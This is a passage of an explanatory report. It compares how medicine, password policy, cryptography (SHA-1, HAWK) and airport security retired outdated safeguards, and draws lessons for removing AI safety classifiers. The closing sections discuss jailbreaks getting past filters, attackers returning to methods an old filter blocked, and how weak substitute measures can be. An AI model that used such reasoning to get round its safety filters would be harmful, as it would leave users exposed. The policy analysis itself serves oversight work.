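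A larger search gave a lower figure. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (2019), Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues examined 3,017 randomised trials and found 396 reversals, none of which were on the earlier list. That is 13% of all the trials, or 24% of the 1,644 that tested established practices. They excluded 19 other candidates because a systematic review, which pools the evidence from many studies, contradicted the single trial. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist. Some of these may not be true reversals, because a trial with too few patients can miss a real benefit.

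At the other extreme, in *Evidence Reversal*, Qureshi (2017) classed 54% of 611 trials of established practices as reversals. Estimates range from 24% to 54%, so the result clearly depends on the journal and on what the researchers count as established. One peer reviewer of the 2019 study, whose comments eLife published with it, doubted that all the "reversed" practices had been widely used. Herrera-Perez and colleagues concede that their definition was broad. A practice qualified if it appeared in guidelines or if they could show that anyone used it outside a trial.

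### Why 40% of tests is not 40% of medicine

None of these figures measures the share of medicine that doesn't work. Science-Based Medicine's *The Science of Clinical Trials* points out that researchers are more likely to study a controversial treatment than a well-established one. The figures therefore leave out treatments that nobody tests in trials, such as setting a broken leg.

The effect can be large. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 practices, doctors doubt 200, half of which don't work, and trust the other 800, of which 5% don't work. In total, 140 practices are useless, or 14%. If researchers test half of the doubted practices and 5% of the trusted ones, they run 140 tests and find 52 useless practices, or 37%. A reader who took 37% as the failure rate for all 1,000 practices would have a figure more than twice the true one.

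Untested practices also call for caution, because nobody knows how many of them work. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, cite a study of a large database of systematic reviews in which the evidence neither supported nor refuted 49% of treatments.

A practice is less likely to be overturned if it had good evidence at the start. *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, by Ruchon, Grad and colleagues, took 408 trials that had passed a check for quality and relevance to family doctors, and reviewed the evidence on them 12 to 17 years later. Only 35 results (9%) had been overturned, 18 for treatments that had looked useful and 17 for treatments that had looked useless. The 9% may be too low, since the team didn't separate results that later research had confirmed from those nobody had tested again.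 It also isn't directly comparable with the 40%, which covers many practices that doctors had adopted without good trials.

### Tight blood-sugar control in intensive care

Critically ill people often have high blood sugar, even if they aren't diabetic, and those who do are more likely to die. In 2001 a team in Leuven, Belgium, tested whether lowering it with insulin would save lives. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, the plan for a later analysis, describes the trial, which had 1,548 patients in one surgical intensive care unit and aimed for blood sugar of 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre. Fewer of the patients under this tight control died. The team's second trial, in 1,200 non-surgical patients at the same hospital, found fewer complications but no overall fall in deaths.

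Two American medical associations nevertheless recommended tight blood-sugar control for the critically ill in 2007 and 2008, citing top-grade evidence. *Quantity Over Quality*, a critique of the measures used to grade American hospitals, reports that a national programme for surgical care also adopted strict control as a quality measure, based on the first trial. Hospitals then began applying the measure to non-surgical patients too.

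The NICE-SUGAR trial, published in March 2009 as *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients*, was four times the size of the first Leuven trial and enrolled patients at many hospitals. Researchers assigned 6,104 people to a blood glucose target of 81 to 108 mg/dL or a looser target of 180 mg/dL or less. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients with the tighter target had died, compared with 24.9% of the others, or one extra death for every 38 patients given the tighter target.

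Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, examined how American hospitals responded to both results, using records of 353,464 patients in 113 intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. They took each patient's most extreme blood-sugar reading from the first day and looked for changes in the trend after each trial came out. The changes in the table are relative, so a rise of 1.7% means 1.7% of the existing share, not 1.7 percentage points.

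| First-day reading | Share before the first Leuven trial | Change after it | Change after NICE-SUGAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight range (80–110) | 17.2% | Up 1.7% a quarter | None |
| Low (under 70) | 3.0% | Up 2.5% a quarter | Down 22.4% at once, then flat |
| High (180 or more) | 40.2% | Down 0.6% a quarter | None |

At a rise of 1.7% a quarter, the share of patients in the tight range would have grown from 17% to about 27% over the seven years between the two trials. That share should have fallen back after NICE-SUGAR, but it didn't. Low blood sugar, the main danger of giving too much insulin, would have risen from 3% of patients to between 5% and 6%. The sudden drop would then have left it between 4% and 5%, still higher than before doctors took up the practice.

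The readings are an imperfect guide to what doctors intended. About a sixth of patients were in the tight range before the first Leuven trial, so a reading in that range doesn't prove that a doctor was aiming for it. The drop in low readings suggests that some doctors did cut back on the most aggressive use of insulin. Still, adoption was slow and steady, and three years after a large trial found that tight control killed people, de-adoption (practitioners ceasing to use a practice) had barely begun.

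Later evidence suggests that tight glucose control is less deadly than it had seemed, but still shows no benefit. Adigbli, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults*, pooled the individual records of about 14,000 patients from 20 trials. Death rates in hospital were almost the same, at 27.3% with tight control and 26.8% without, but tight control made severe low blood sugar 3.4 times as likely. They found no group of patients that it helped.

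Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2013), in *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand*, studied 49 intensive care units and found that none had practised tight control before or after NICE-SUGAR, so they had no such practice to drop. In an earlier survey, however, 41% of units had claimed to use tight control for at least some patients. The paper also cites a German study in which 65% of units believed they kept patients with sepsis under tight control, but only 6% of the patients had blood sugar in that range. Anyone relying on hospitals' own reports would have badly overestimated how far the practice had spread, and could just as easily have overestimated how far it later declined.

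### A treatment that doctors dropped fast

Before 2002, doctors prescribed hormone therapy to millions of women after menopause, partly in the hope of preventing heart disease. In July of that year, the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, stopped its test of a combined hormone pill early because the women taking it had more breast cancer, heart disease and strokes. Adam Hersh and colleagues later found that US prescriptions for the main brand of that pill fell by two-thirds within a year.

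*Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* (Niven, Mrklas and colleagues, 2015), a review of research on how doctors abandon treatments, lists seven studies of hormone therapy. All seven found that its use fell.

Proof of harm can't fully explain the decline in hormone therapy, since NICE-SUGAR also found harm. Another likely reason is that a woman who read about the hormone therapy trial could stop taking her pills, whereas an unconscious patient in intensive care has no say in an insulin target. However, one study in the review couldn't determine whether patients or doctors had started the decline, and another found that companies spent much less on promoting hormone therapy after the trial.

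Hormone therapy is also easier to give up than strict blood sugar control. It can end when a prescription isn't renewed. Intensive care units still needed insulin, so they had to pick a new blood sugar target, rewrite their protocols and retrain nurses. American hospitals had also been graded on strict control, which gave them a reason to keep it.

Publicity also looks important, judging by the response to an earlier trial of the same hormone pill. That trial found no protection against heart disease either, but it studied women who already had the disease. The review cites a study in which use fell more after the Women's Health Initiative, when the news concerned healthy women, than after the earlier trial. There are too few cases to tell how much each of these differences mattered.

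Prasad and Ioannidis guessed in 2014 that doctors might readily give up practices that are a nuisance to carry out, such as tight blood-sugar control. The American data published a year later don't support this.

### What helps doctors stop

Niven and colleagues published the broadest review of what makes de-adoption work. They screened more than 26,000 publications and kept 109, of which 39 measured whether use of a practice had fallen. In 13 of these, someone had tried to reduce use, and it fell in all 13. In the other 26, researchers only tracked use after the evidence came out, and it fell in 23.

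This seems to be only weak evidence for active effort, because chance alone would put all three failures in the second group about 28% of the time. Nine of the 13 successes followed a drug's withdrawal from the market, and seven of those nine concerned the same painkiller, rofecoxib. Use would be expected to fall once people couldn't buy the drug. A fall of any size counted as a success, and researchers may be more inclined to publish a study when something changed. Only one of the 13 was a randomised trial. In it, family doctors sent patients a leaflet on cutting down unnecessary stomach medicine, and use fell.

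The review is more informative about warnings, which leave the decision to doctors who are already in the habit of prescribing the drug. Doctors kept prescribing the diet drug fenfluramine after reports of harm and stopped when it left the market. A prominent safety warning from the US drug regulator had no effect on prescriptions of cisapride, a stomach drug.

Withdrawing a bad treatment can also lead people to abandon good ones. After rofecoxib was withdrawn, patients and doctors in several countries also turned away from related drugs that were still on sale, mostly in favor of older painkillers. Doctors made a similar shift when they gave up some blood-pressure drugs. People seem to find it easier to stop one treatment if they can start another, which makes a reversal look more like a replacement than the definitions suggest.

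More recent trials have tested methods that don't depend on a ban. In 2021, Libby Haskell and colleagues reported a trial in 26 hospitals in Australia and New Zealand, where doctors were giving babies with bronchiolitis, a common lung infection, X-rays and drugs that don't help. Half of the hospitals, chosen at random, appointed local leaders, trained their staff and regularly showed them figures on their own practice. In those hospitals, 85% of babies got none of five useless treatments on their first day in hospital, compared with 73% in the others.

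Stephen Persell and colleagues tried social pressure in American clinics in 2024. When a doctor was about to order a test or treatment that does older patients little good, the computer displayed a message about possible harm and prompted the doctor to enter a reason, which colleagues could read in the patient's record. Doctors who got the messages ordered fewer such tests and treatments than doctors in clinics without the messages. In effect, this moved the burden of proof to doctors who wanted to continue a practice.

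Both trials concerned practices that people repeat many times a day, and neither shows what happens once the attention ends. Only two of the 109 publications in the review by Niven and colleagues discussed how to keep a practice from coming back. The reviewers expected changes in funding to be among the most powerful tools, but found no study in which anyone had cut funding in response to a reversal.

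Stopping a practice is easier before it spreads. In 2005 the US regulator allowed the use of a stent, a small mesh tube, to treat narrowed arteries in the brain. The only evidence was a study without a comparison group, which showed that the stent widened the artery. In 2006 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, decided to pay for the stent only inside a randomised trial, and kept to this when the manufacturer objected. In the trial, reported in 2011, 14.7% of patients who got the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those on medical treatment alone. Prasad and Ioannidis estimate that a few hundred Americans had received it by then. Without Medicare's decision, many thousands could have received it, and doctors would have had to give up an established practice.

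### Evidence that brings a practice back

Supporters of a contradicted practice often look for new evidence in its favour. Prasad and Ioannidis give the example of heart stents for people with stable angina, which is chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion. In 2007 the COURAGE trial found that fitting a stent routinely was no better than starting with good medical treatment. Use of the procedure fell by 13% nationally in the next month, but by 2010 it was back at its old level. (That figure comes from a newspaper. The review by Niven and colleagues lists a study in which the fall lasted for up to two years.)

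In 2012 another trial, FAME 2, seemed to show that stents worked after all. Doctors used a better test of blood flow to choose patients, and those who got stents needed fewer procedures later, but there was no difference in deaths from heart disease, heart attacks or strokes. Prasad and Ioannidis calculate that doctors placed ten stents to avoid one later procedure, compared with twelve in COURAGE. The new result was therefore much like the old one, and looked better only because the researchers had chosen a measure of success that was easier to meet.

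Prasad and Ioannidis propose a rule to prevent this. Any evidence used to revive a contradicted practice, in whole or in part, should come from studies with outcomes and comparison groups "at least as rigorous" as those in the study that contradicted it. Until then, insurers could restrict payment and regulators could consider narrowing their approval. FAME 2 would not have met this standard, because it found fewer repeat procedures, which is a lesser outcome than fewer deaths.

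Supporters of tight blood-sugar control later tested it again, much more fairly. *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU* (2023) reported a randomised trial in patients who did not get early feeding through a vein, which raises blood sugar. Greet Van den Berghe, who had led the Leuven trials, was among the researchers. The new trial could show whether the benefit in Leuven had depended on how the hospital fed its patients. The EE+ POEM Archive's summary of the results is titled *Tight glucose control does not decrease ICU care or deaths*.

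The rule's weakness is that it relies on the first trial to contradict a practice. If that trial was too small or enrolled the wrong patients, matching its rigour proves little. A practice that fails on average may still help a minority of patients who are hard to study separately, as Niven and colleagues note in their review.

Hospital precautions against infection raise a question about the burden of proof that is closer to AI safety. Many hospitals require staff to put on gowns and gloves before they touch patients who carry resistant bacteria. Two randomised trials found no benefit on their main measures, but hospitals didn't change the rule. Prasad and Ioannidis quote an editorial arguing that the likelihood of harm, more than clear evidence of benefit, should decide whether to use such precautions. They object that this keeps a precaution in place until someone proves it harmful, while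 it uses up money and distracts from better methods. I think they're right when a precaution's failure would lead to a treatable infection, but their argument is harder to defend when failure could do far more harm.

### How long a guideline lasts

Most doctors learn about the evidence through guidelines, and a guideline can keep recommending a practice long after the evidence no longer supports it. In 2001, Paul Shekelle and colleagues reassessed 17 guidelines from an American government agency. They estimated that half would be out of date in just under six years, and advised checking each one every three years.

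Individual recommendations stay current longer than whole guidelines. Laura Martínez García and colleagues followed 113 recommendations from Spanish guidelines and reported in 2014 that about one in five was out of date after three years. If each recommendation independently has an 81% chance of still being current after three years, the chance that all ten in a short guideline are current is 0.81^10, or 12%. A reviewer who judges the guideline only as a whole will either discard a lot of good advice or keep some bad advice.

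Mark Neuman and colleagues tracked 619 of the strongest recommendations from the main American heart associations through revisions of their guidelines. The associations kept 80%, downgraded or reversed 9% and omitted 11%. They kept about 90% of the recommendations that rested on several randomised trials. For the others, the odds of being downgraded, reversed or omitted were about three times as high. This fits the finding by Ruchon and colleagues that well-tested results tend to last. As with AI frameworks, readers may have to guess whether a recommendation was omitted because it was wrong or merely to make room for others.

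A recommendation can also become outdated because conditions change. Doctors used to advise many healthy people to take aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. Ruchon and colleagues explain that heart disease then became less common, partly because fewer people smoked, so aspirin had fewer heart attacks to prevent. It still caused bleeding as often as before. The early trials may have been correct for the patients they studied, but the balance of benefit and harm had since shifted.

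Guideline writers have tried several ways of retiring old advice, the simplest of which is an expiry date. Until it closed in 2018, the main American database of guidelines removed any that nobody had reviewed within five years. This stops readers from relying on old advice by accident, but the limit is the same however fast a field moves. Five years is too long for advice on a new drug and may be shorter than necessary for advice on splinting a finger.

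A "living" guideline is monitored continuously instead of being reviewed on a set date. A standing team watches for new trials and rewrites a single recommendation when the evidence on it changes, without waiting to revise the rest. The World Health Organization did this for COVID-19 drugs, when trial results were arriving every few weeks. Keeping a permanent team is expensive, so the method suits very important questions on which new evidence is likely.

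Other bodies publish lists of practices to avoid. England's health guidance institute, NICE, which has no connection with the trial, had issued 1,347 "do not do" recommendations by the time of Niven and colleagues' review. In the Choosing Wisely campaign, American medical societies each name practices in their own field that doctors and patients should question. Herrera-Perez and colleagues point out that such lists depend on what the societies choose to report and often include only practices on which most experts already agree. The lists are therefore least likely to include the practices that doctors most want to defend.

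A list on its own doesn't change practice much, either. The review cites a study in which reminders about two of the English recommendations, on caesarean sections for women with hepatitis and on fertility procedures, made no detectable difference to what doctors did. Lists can also blur the difference between unproven practices and those shown not to work. Researchers who searched 65 systematic reviews for practices to drop flagged 28, but most of those lacked good evidence of a benefit rather than having good evidence that there was none.

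### Where the comparison with AI holds

A developer can test a filter on an AI model much as researchers test a drug, by applying it to some requests and not others and counting what happens. It could assign ordinary requests at random to an old classifier or a new one and learn within days which refuses more harmless questions, and it would have far more data than any hospital. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it compared its classifier designs, though it did not assign attackers to them at random.

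As with the hospitals, what an AI company says it does can differ from what it does. Comparing versions of its safety framework shows only what it said, just as reading a medical guideline doesn't show how patients were treated. Anthropic promised a sixfold buffer that it couldn't measure, much as German hospitals believed in a blood-sugar target that few of their patients reached. Deleting a measure that nobody has been carrying out changes little, but the measure's record can't show whether it would have worked.

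The history of tight control also shows the risk of turning a measure into a target too early. Once a quality programme had adopted a target based on one trial at one hospital, the target was hard to withdraw. Lawmakers who copy a safeguard from a company's framework into a statute run the same risk unless they also provide a way to remove it.

### Where it breaks down

Most of what a framework contains can't be tested in a trial. A promise to pause, a rule on who reads a risk report or a duty to hire outside testers applies to a whole company at once, and too few companies have frameworks to make a trial possible. Researchers can compare a company before and after a change, but so much else changes in AI within a year that the comparison is weak. Doctors have learned to distrust this kind of evidence. In a review by Niven and colleagues, 16 publications gave the original reason for adopting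 a practice that doctors should later drop, and 10 of them cited studies without random assignment.

AI safeguards also face people who try to defeat them. Medicine faces something similar when bacteria evolve resistance, but bacteria can't learn that guidelines have changed. If a trial shows that a filter stops nothing, attackers may learn that the developer has removed it and go back to the methods it used to block. Removing the filter would then have made a correct result false. The revival rule therefore needs an exception in AI. A developer that sees a new attack an old filter would have stopped should be free to restore the filter the same day, without first running a trial as rigorous as the one that retired it.

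The hardest difference to get around is that the worst outcomes are rare. NICE-SUGAR could detect a difference in deaths with 6,000 patients because a quarter of them died. Suppose that one user in a million would cause a disaster with a certain safeguard in place, and that removing it would double the rate. For rare events, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the change needs roughly

users in each group = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

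where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With one and two in a million, that comes to about 24 million users in each group. The trial could be large enough, since more than a billion people use AI, but the researchers would have to sit through about 70 disasters to get their answer.

Developers therefore have to measure something easier, such as how often testers get past a filter. Medicine also relies on substitute measures, and they have misled doctors. The case for the brain stent was that it widened arteries, which it did, but it also more than doubled the rate of strokes and deaths. A filter's success rate against hired testers may be just as poor a predictor of disasters if real attackers are more patient or get what they need from a model without a filter. Uplift trials with novices measure something closer to the outcome that matters, but they are slow enough for new models to overtake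 them, as happened with Anthropic's biology trial.

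## How have computer and airport security removed obsolete rules?

In computer and airport security, an attacker may notice that a protection has been removed, a problem that medicine mostly lacks. People in both fields have removed old rules anyway, sometimes after publishing careful measurements and once with almost no figures.

### Forced password changes

For decades, many employers and universities made people change their passwords every few months. When the rule was new, cracking a password could take months, so people might change it before an attacker had cracked it. Changing it would also lock out anyone who had stolen the old password.

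The US Defense Department's 1985 password guideline put the first argument into a formula:

chance of a correct guess = password lifetime × guesses per day / number of possible passwords

Changing passwords more often lowers the chance that an attacker finds each one, but the attacker gets another try with every new password. If an attacker needs a year to try every possible password, a password that never changes will be found within the year. With four random passwords, each lasting three months, the attacker has a 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%, chance of finding at least one. Once computers can try every password in a day, changing it every three months doesn't stop the attacker.

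The second argument works only if people choose a new password that is hard to guess from the old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested this at the University of North Carolina, which required a password change every three months. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 disused accounts and cracked enough of them to study 7,752 accounts. They wrote a program that starts from an old password and tries the small changes people tend to make, such as raising a digit by one, capitalising a letter or moving a symbol. They used four-fifths of the accounts to determine which changes the program should try first, and tested it on the rest.

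Given an old password, the program could find a later one in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average. An attacker could work that fast on stolen files, where nothing limits the number of guesses. Websites often lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but the program still broke 17% of accounts using a shorter list of changes, with fewer than five guesses on average. People who had made small changes before tended to make them again, and the program broke 63% of their accounts.

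Strong passwords gave only partial protection. The program broke 54% of accounts in the weakest fifth by password strength and 22% in the next fifth, but at least 40% in each of the three strongest fifths. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people who had worked hard on one good password didn't want to invent another.

The 41% is probably a little high, because the researchers had to leave out accounts whose passwords they couldn't crack. If none of those were vulnerable, the figure would drop to about 31%. The rule still kept the program out of more than half of the accounts. Without data from a similar place that had no such rule, the researchers couldn't tell whether forced changes made people choose weaker passwords. But they had measured how well the rule did its main job, apparently for the first time in its 25 years as standard practice. They suggested dropping it, perhaps requiring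 much longer passwords instead.

*Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) questioned the rule again, along with other standard advice. The position of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, mattered most because its guidelines apply to federal agencies and influence many other organisations. In 2017 NIST wrote that organisations "should not" require regular password changes. Its 2025 revision, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025), turned this recommendation into a prohibition. Organisations that follow it "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", but they must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen a password.

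Other organisations have followed unevenly. Microsoft removed password expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. The payment card industry's security standard still lists changing passwords every 90 days as one way to protect accounts that have only a password, and some websites still tell users to pick a new password every month or two. Reliable figures on how many still do this are hard to find.

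### Planned retirement in cryptography

NIST didn't plan in advance to end forced password changes, but it does plan for cryptographic algorithms becoming insecure. Its standard *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* gives each algorithm a status for each use.

| Status | What users may do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Use the algorithm, following any guidance that applies |
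| Deprecated | Keep using it, but accept some risk |
| Legacy use | Only process data it already protects, for example to check an old signature |
| Disallowed | Stop using it for that job |

NIST first announced its transition plans in 2005, according to slides by NIST's Roginsky and Vassilev (2015). It also had a "restricted" status, which it retired after 2015.

The history of SHA-1 shows how the system works. SHA-1 is a hash function that turns a message of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. When someone signs a document digitally, the software signs the fingerprint. If an attacker can make a harmless document and a harmful one with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on the first will also be valid for the second. Finding a collision in SHA-1 by brute force should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In 2005, researchers described a method that needed about 2⁶⁹, some 2,000 times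 fewer. This was still too much computation to carry out, but it meant that SHA-1 was weaker than intended.

NIST acted on the theory without waiting for a real collision. Its policy page on hash functions, last revised in substance in 2022, records that in March 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical and to switch to the newer SHA-2 functions after 2010. The deadline slipped, and Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022) reports that NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for signatures in 2013, with limited exceptions. Researchers did not produce a collision in practice until 2017.

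But NIST still let agencies use SHA-1 to check old signatures, because otherwise they couldn't have verified old documents. Agencies could also use it to authenticate messages with a secret key, where collisions do much less harm. NIST didn't set an end date for these uses until December 2022. After December 31, 2030, it will move any approved product that still offers SHA-1 to a historical list, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030* reports that the federal government won't be allowed to buy such products. When NIST announced the date, its validation programme listed 2,272 products that offered SHA-1.

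Retiring SHA-1 will have taken 25 years from the first serious attack. Part of that delay was reasonable because NIST removed the dangerous use first and left the safer ones for later. However, NIST took eight years to disallow new SHA-1 signatures, even though SHA-2 was ready when the attack appeared.

### Today's public-key methods

NIST is now retiring algorithms that nobody has publicly broken at the key sizes in use. These include public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic curves, which web browsers, banks and software updates rely on. A large enough quantum computer could break them. Nobody has built one yet, but an attacker can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later. In NIST's draft plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) also warn that a new algorithm can take 10 to 20 years to come into full use after it is standardized.

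The draft would deprecate common versions of these methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a presidential order of June 2026 set earlier dates for the most important federal systems. These systems must use quantum-resistant methods for agreeing on encryption keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes the order as moving the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. But Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) says agencies still have until 2035 to finish, and Encryption Consulting, a security firm, cites a White House budget office memo with the same date.

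AI then raised doubts about whether the timetable was fast enough. On December 2, 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up the transition. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports similar calls from British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but also wanted businesses to move quickly.

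None of the official dates appears to have changed as a result. The NSA had already set its nearest deadline of January 1, 2027, after which new national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

Two days before the agencies' statement, Anthropic published results that weaken the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company said the method doesn't break either standard in practice, but it has slightly less long-term confidence in them than before. The NSA's guidance left both in place, and agencies still have to leave the old methods, which they expect to fail. Otto describes the usual answer, "crypto-agility", which means knowing where a system uses cryptography and building the system so that its algorithms can be swapped without rebuilding everything else. For systems that can't change yet, the NSA suggests using longer keys for the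 old methods as a stopgap, such as 3,072-bit RSA.

### HAWK, withdrawn in a day

An algorithm is much easier to retire before anyone depends on it. HAWK, published in 2022, was a candidate for a new quantum-resistant signature standard. In May 2026, NIST chose it as one of nine candidates for the third round of a competition, partly for its strong performance.

In June 2026, four researchers argued that an attacker could recover secret keys for the HAWK signature scheme in polynomial time, which would mean that longer keys added little protection. They didn't claim to have broken HAWK, because their argument relied on assumptions they hadn't tested. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes building the attack in two days with help from AI models. A crucial step worked in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a small version, but in none of 51 attempts after he doubled the size. He published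 his objection ten days after the original paper, and HAWK stayed in the competition.

Meanwhile, an Anthropic researcher and the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found a different attack that was sound. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the company told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on July 28. The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys. For a small test version of HAWK, it cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic released code that, according to The Hacker News (2026), can recover a key for this version in under four hours on a large server.

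The versions meant for real use were still impractical to break. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two, the estimated number of operations needed fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. But NIST's lowest security level calls for roughly 2¹⁴³, so HAWK no longer met the standard it was competing to meet. The designers could have doubled the size of the keys, but HAWK would then have lost the efficiency that made it attractive. They withdrew it on July 29, about 17 hours after the public announcement according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026), though they had known about the attack for weeks.

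Nobody had to replace any products, and no signed documents depended on HAWK. Eight other candidates remained, and HAWK's designers can still repair it without hurry. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the team had deliberately pushed the design towards maximum efficiency and gone "one step too far". He was glad to have time to understand the ideas properly without the pressure of standardisation. If NIST had adopted HAWK before the attack was found, the attack might have led to another retirement like SHA-1's.

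### Shoes at American airports

In December 2001, Richard Reid tried to light explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami, but passengers and crew stopped him. American airport screeners then began to check more shoes, and in 2006 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required nearly all passengers to take theirs off, citing a continuing threat.

The TSA hoped that a machine would eventually let travellers keep their shoes on. By 2012 it had tried four devices for scanning shoes on people's feet and rejected them all because they didn't detect weapons and explosives well enough. Instead, it relaxed the rule for some people. Children of 12 and under could keep their shoes on from 2011, and people of 75 and over from 2012. Members of PreCheck, a programme that vets travellers in advance, could also keep theirs on.

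On July 8, 2025, Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, ended the shoe-removal rule for the airport passengers it still covered. She said that screening technology had improved and that airports had other layers of security. Her department also wanted shorter waits and happier travellers. Screeners can still ask someone to take off their shoes if they want a closer look.

Reid's bomb was real, and a shoe is easier to inspect on an X-ray belt than on a foot. Still, critics had long called the shoe-removal rule security theater, and they may have been right. Whether the rule was worth the trouble depends on how many more shoe bombs screeners would catch with it than without it. The TSA doesn't appear to have published an estimate when it introduced the rule or when it ended it. Officials also didn't say publicly how well the new equipment detects explosives in shoes that people are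 wearing.

There is a case for secrecy, because an attacker could use detection rates to decide what to try. But the department could have let independent testers see the figures and publish an overall verdict, much as METR did with Anthropic's research data. The TSA might also have gotten some evidence from the partial exemptions by sending testers with dummy explosives through both kinds of lane. Counting attacks would have provided very little evidence, because shoe-bomb attempts are so rare.

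### Why some removals took so long

| Measure | Who had the evidence | Who could decide | Was a replacement ready? | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced password changes | Outside researchers, once a university gave them data | NIST for federal agencies, other organisations for themselves | Yes, a change after evidence of theft | 7 years from the study to advice against it, 15 to a ban |
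| SHA-1 | Anyone who read the research | NIST for federal agencies, software makers for everyone else | Yes, SHA-2 | 8 years from the attack for new signatures, 25 for all uses |
| HAWK | Anthropic and the designers first, then anyone | The designers | Yes, other candidates and existing standards | 1 day after publication |
| Shoe removal | The government | The government | Officials said so, without giving figures | 19 years after the rule became general |

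Public evidence wasn't enough to make removal fast. Thousands of products used SHA-1, and although its weakness was public, each maker had to do some work to remove it. HAWK had the same kind of public evidence but no users, so nobody had to replace it.

The shoe rule didn't have that obstacle, because the government could end it with an announcement and passengers needed no new equipment. Officials were slow to end it for other reasons, probably including fear of blame if another bomber got through. Password expiry was also easy to switch off, but thousands of organisations had to make that decision, and many had to satisfy auditors.

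Removing an AI developer's classifier is more like ending the shoe rule than retiring SHA-1. The developer can switch the classifier off in a day and holds most of the evidence on whether that would be safe. Few outsiders would have to change anything, so little would slow down an unsafe removal.

### What AI safety frameworks could copy

Developers could adopt NIST's statuses without waiting for better science. At present, a safety framework usually either contains a measure or doesn't. A developer could instead mark a saturated test as deprecated and keep running it to compare models, but stop counting a good result as evidence that a model is safe. The developer could also allow an old filter for "legacy use" on the weaker models that already use it and disallow it for new ones, much as Anthropic did with its classifiers in November 2026.

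Removals would also be easier to understand if each use of a measure had its own status. When NIST disallowed SHA-1 for new signatures, it said which other uses could continue. A developer that retires a test could likewise say whether it still uses the test internally, what now triggers the safeguards that depended on it, and when the new trigger takes effect.

Developers could copy the password rule's switch from a calendar to evidence. A framework might require a new round of attacks on a classifier whenever someone finds a serious jailbreak. Attacks at fixed intervals are still worth keeping, because a developer may never hear about a jailbreak that an attacker keeps private, whereas a stolen password may show up in a leaked list.

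The HAWK example suggests that a safeguard should be tested hard before anyone relies on it. A developer could invite outsiders to attack a proposed classifier or monitoring system before promising it in a framework, and certainly before legislators write it into law. As in crypto-agility, it could also keep a second safeguard ready and test whether staff can switch to it quickly. A second safeguard costs money, but without one, a developer that learns its only filter has failed must leave the model exposed or take it offline.

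Some of cryptography's best features are harder to transfer because they depend on an agreed test of failure. HAWK's designers and critics measured attacks by how much computing work they needed, and NIST had published how much work an attack should need if a scheme is secure. So the designers could accept defeat within a day, and Saarinen could show that the June attack was no reason to withdraw. AI developers have no comparable number for a filter, and Anthropic's promise of "equally or more robust" protections doesn't supply one, so a label such as "deprecated" only records the developer's opinion.

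A developer could still set its own test in advance. It might promise to replace a classifier if a team of a stated size and skill finds a universal jailbreak within a stated number of hours. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could see whether the developer kept its promise.

Fixed end dates are the riskiest practice for AI developers to copy. NIST can announce an algorithm's end date years ahead because published attacks stay known, and later attacks can only make the algorithm weaker. An AI filter can become more valuable again if attackers return to an old method, and a new model can make a safeguard inadequate within months. NIST also publishes its algorithms in full, so anyone can look for weaknesses, whereas AI developers keep the details of their classifiers secret. An end date for an AI safeguard would therefore make more sense as a deadline for deciding whether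 to keep it, with the safeguard staying on until the developer decides.

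## How can one judge whether a particular removal is justified?

A developer deciding whether to drop a safeguard, and outsiders judging that decision, can work through seven checks. The sequence is a synthesis of evidence from AI, medicine and security. No framework, law or guideline contains all of it, but developers and lawmakers already require parts of it.

| Check | Question | Existing requirements |
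|---|---|---|
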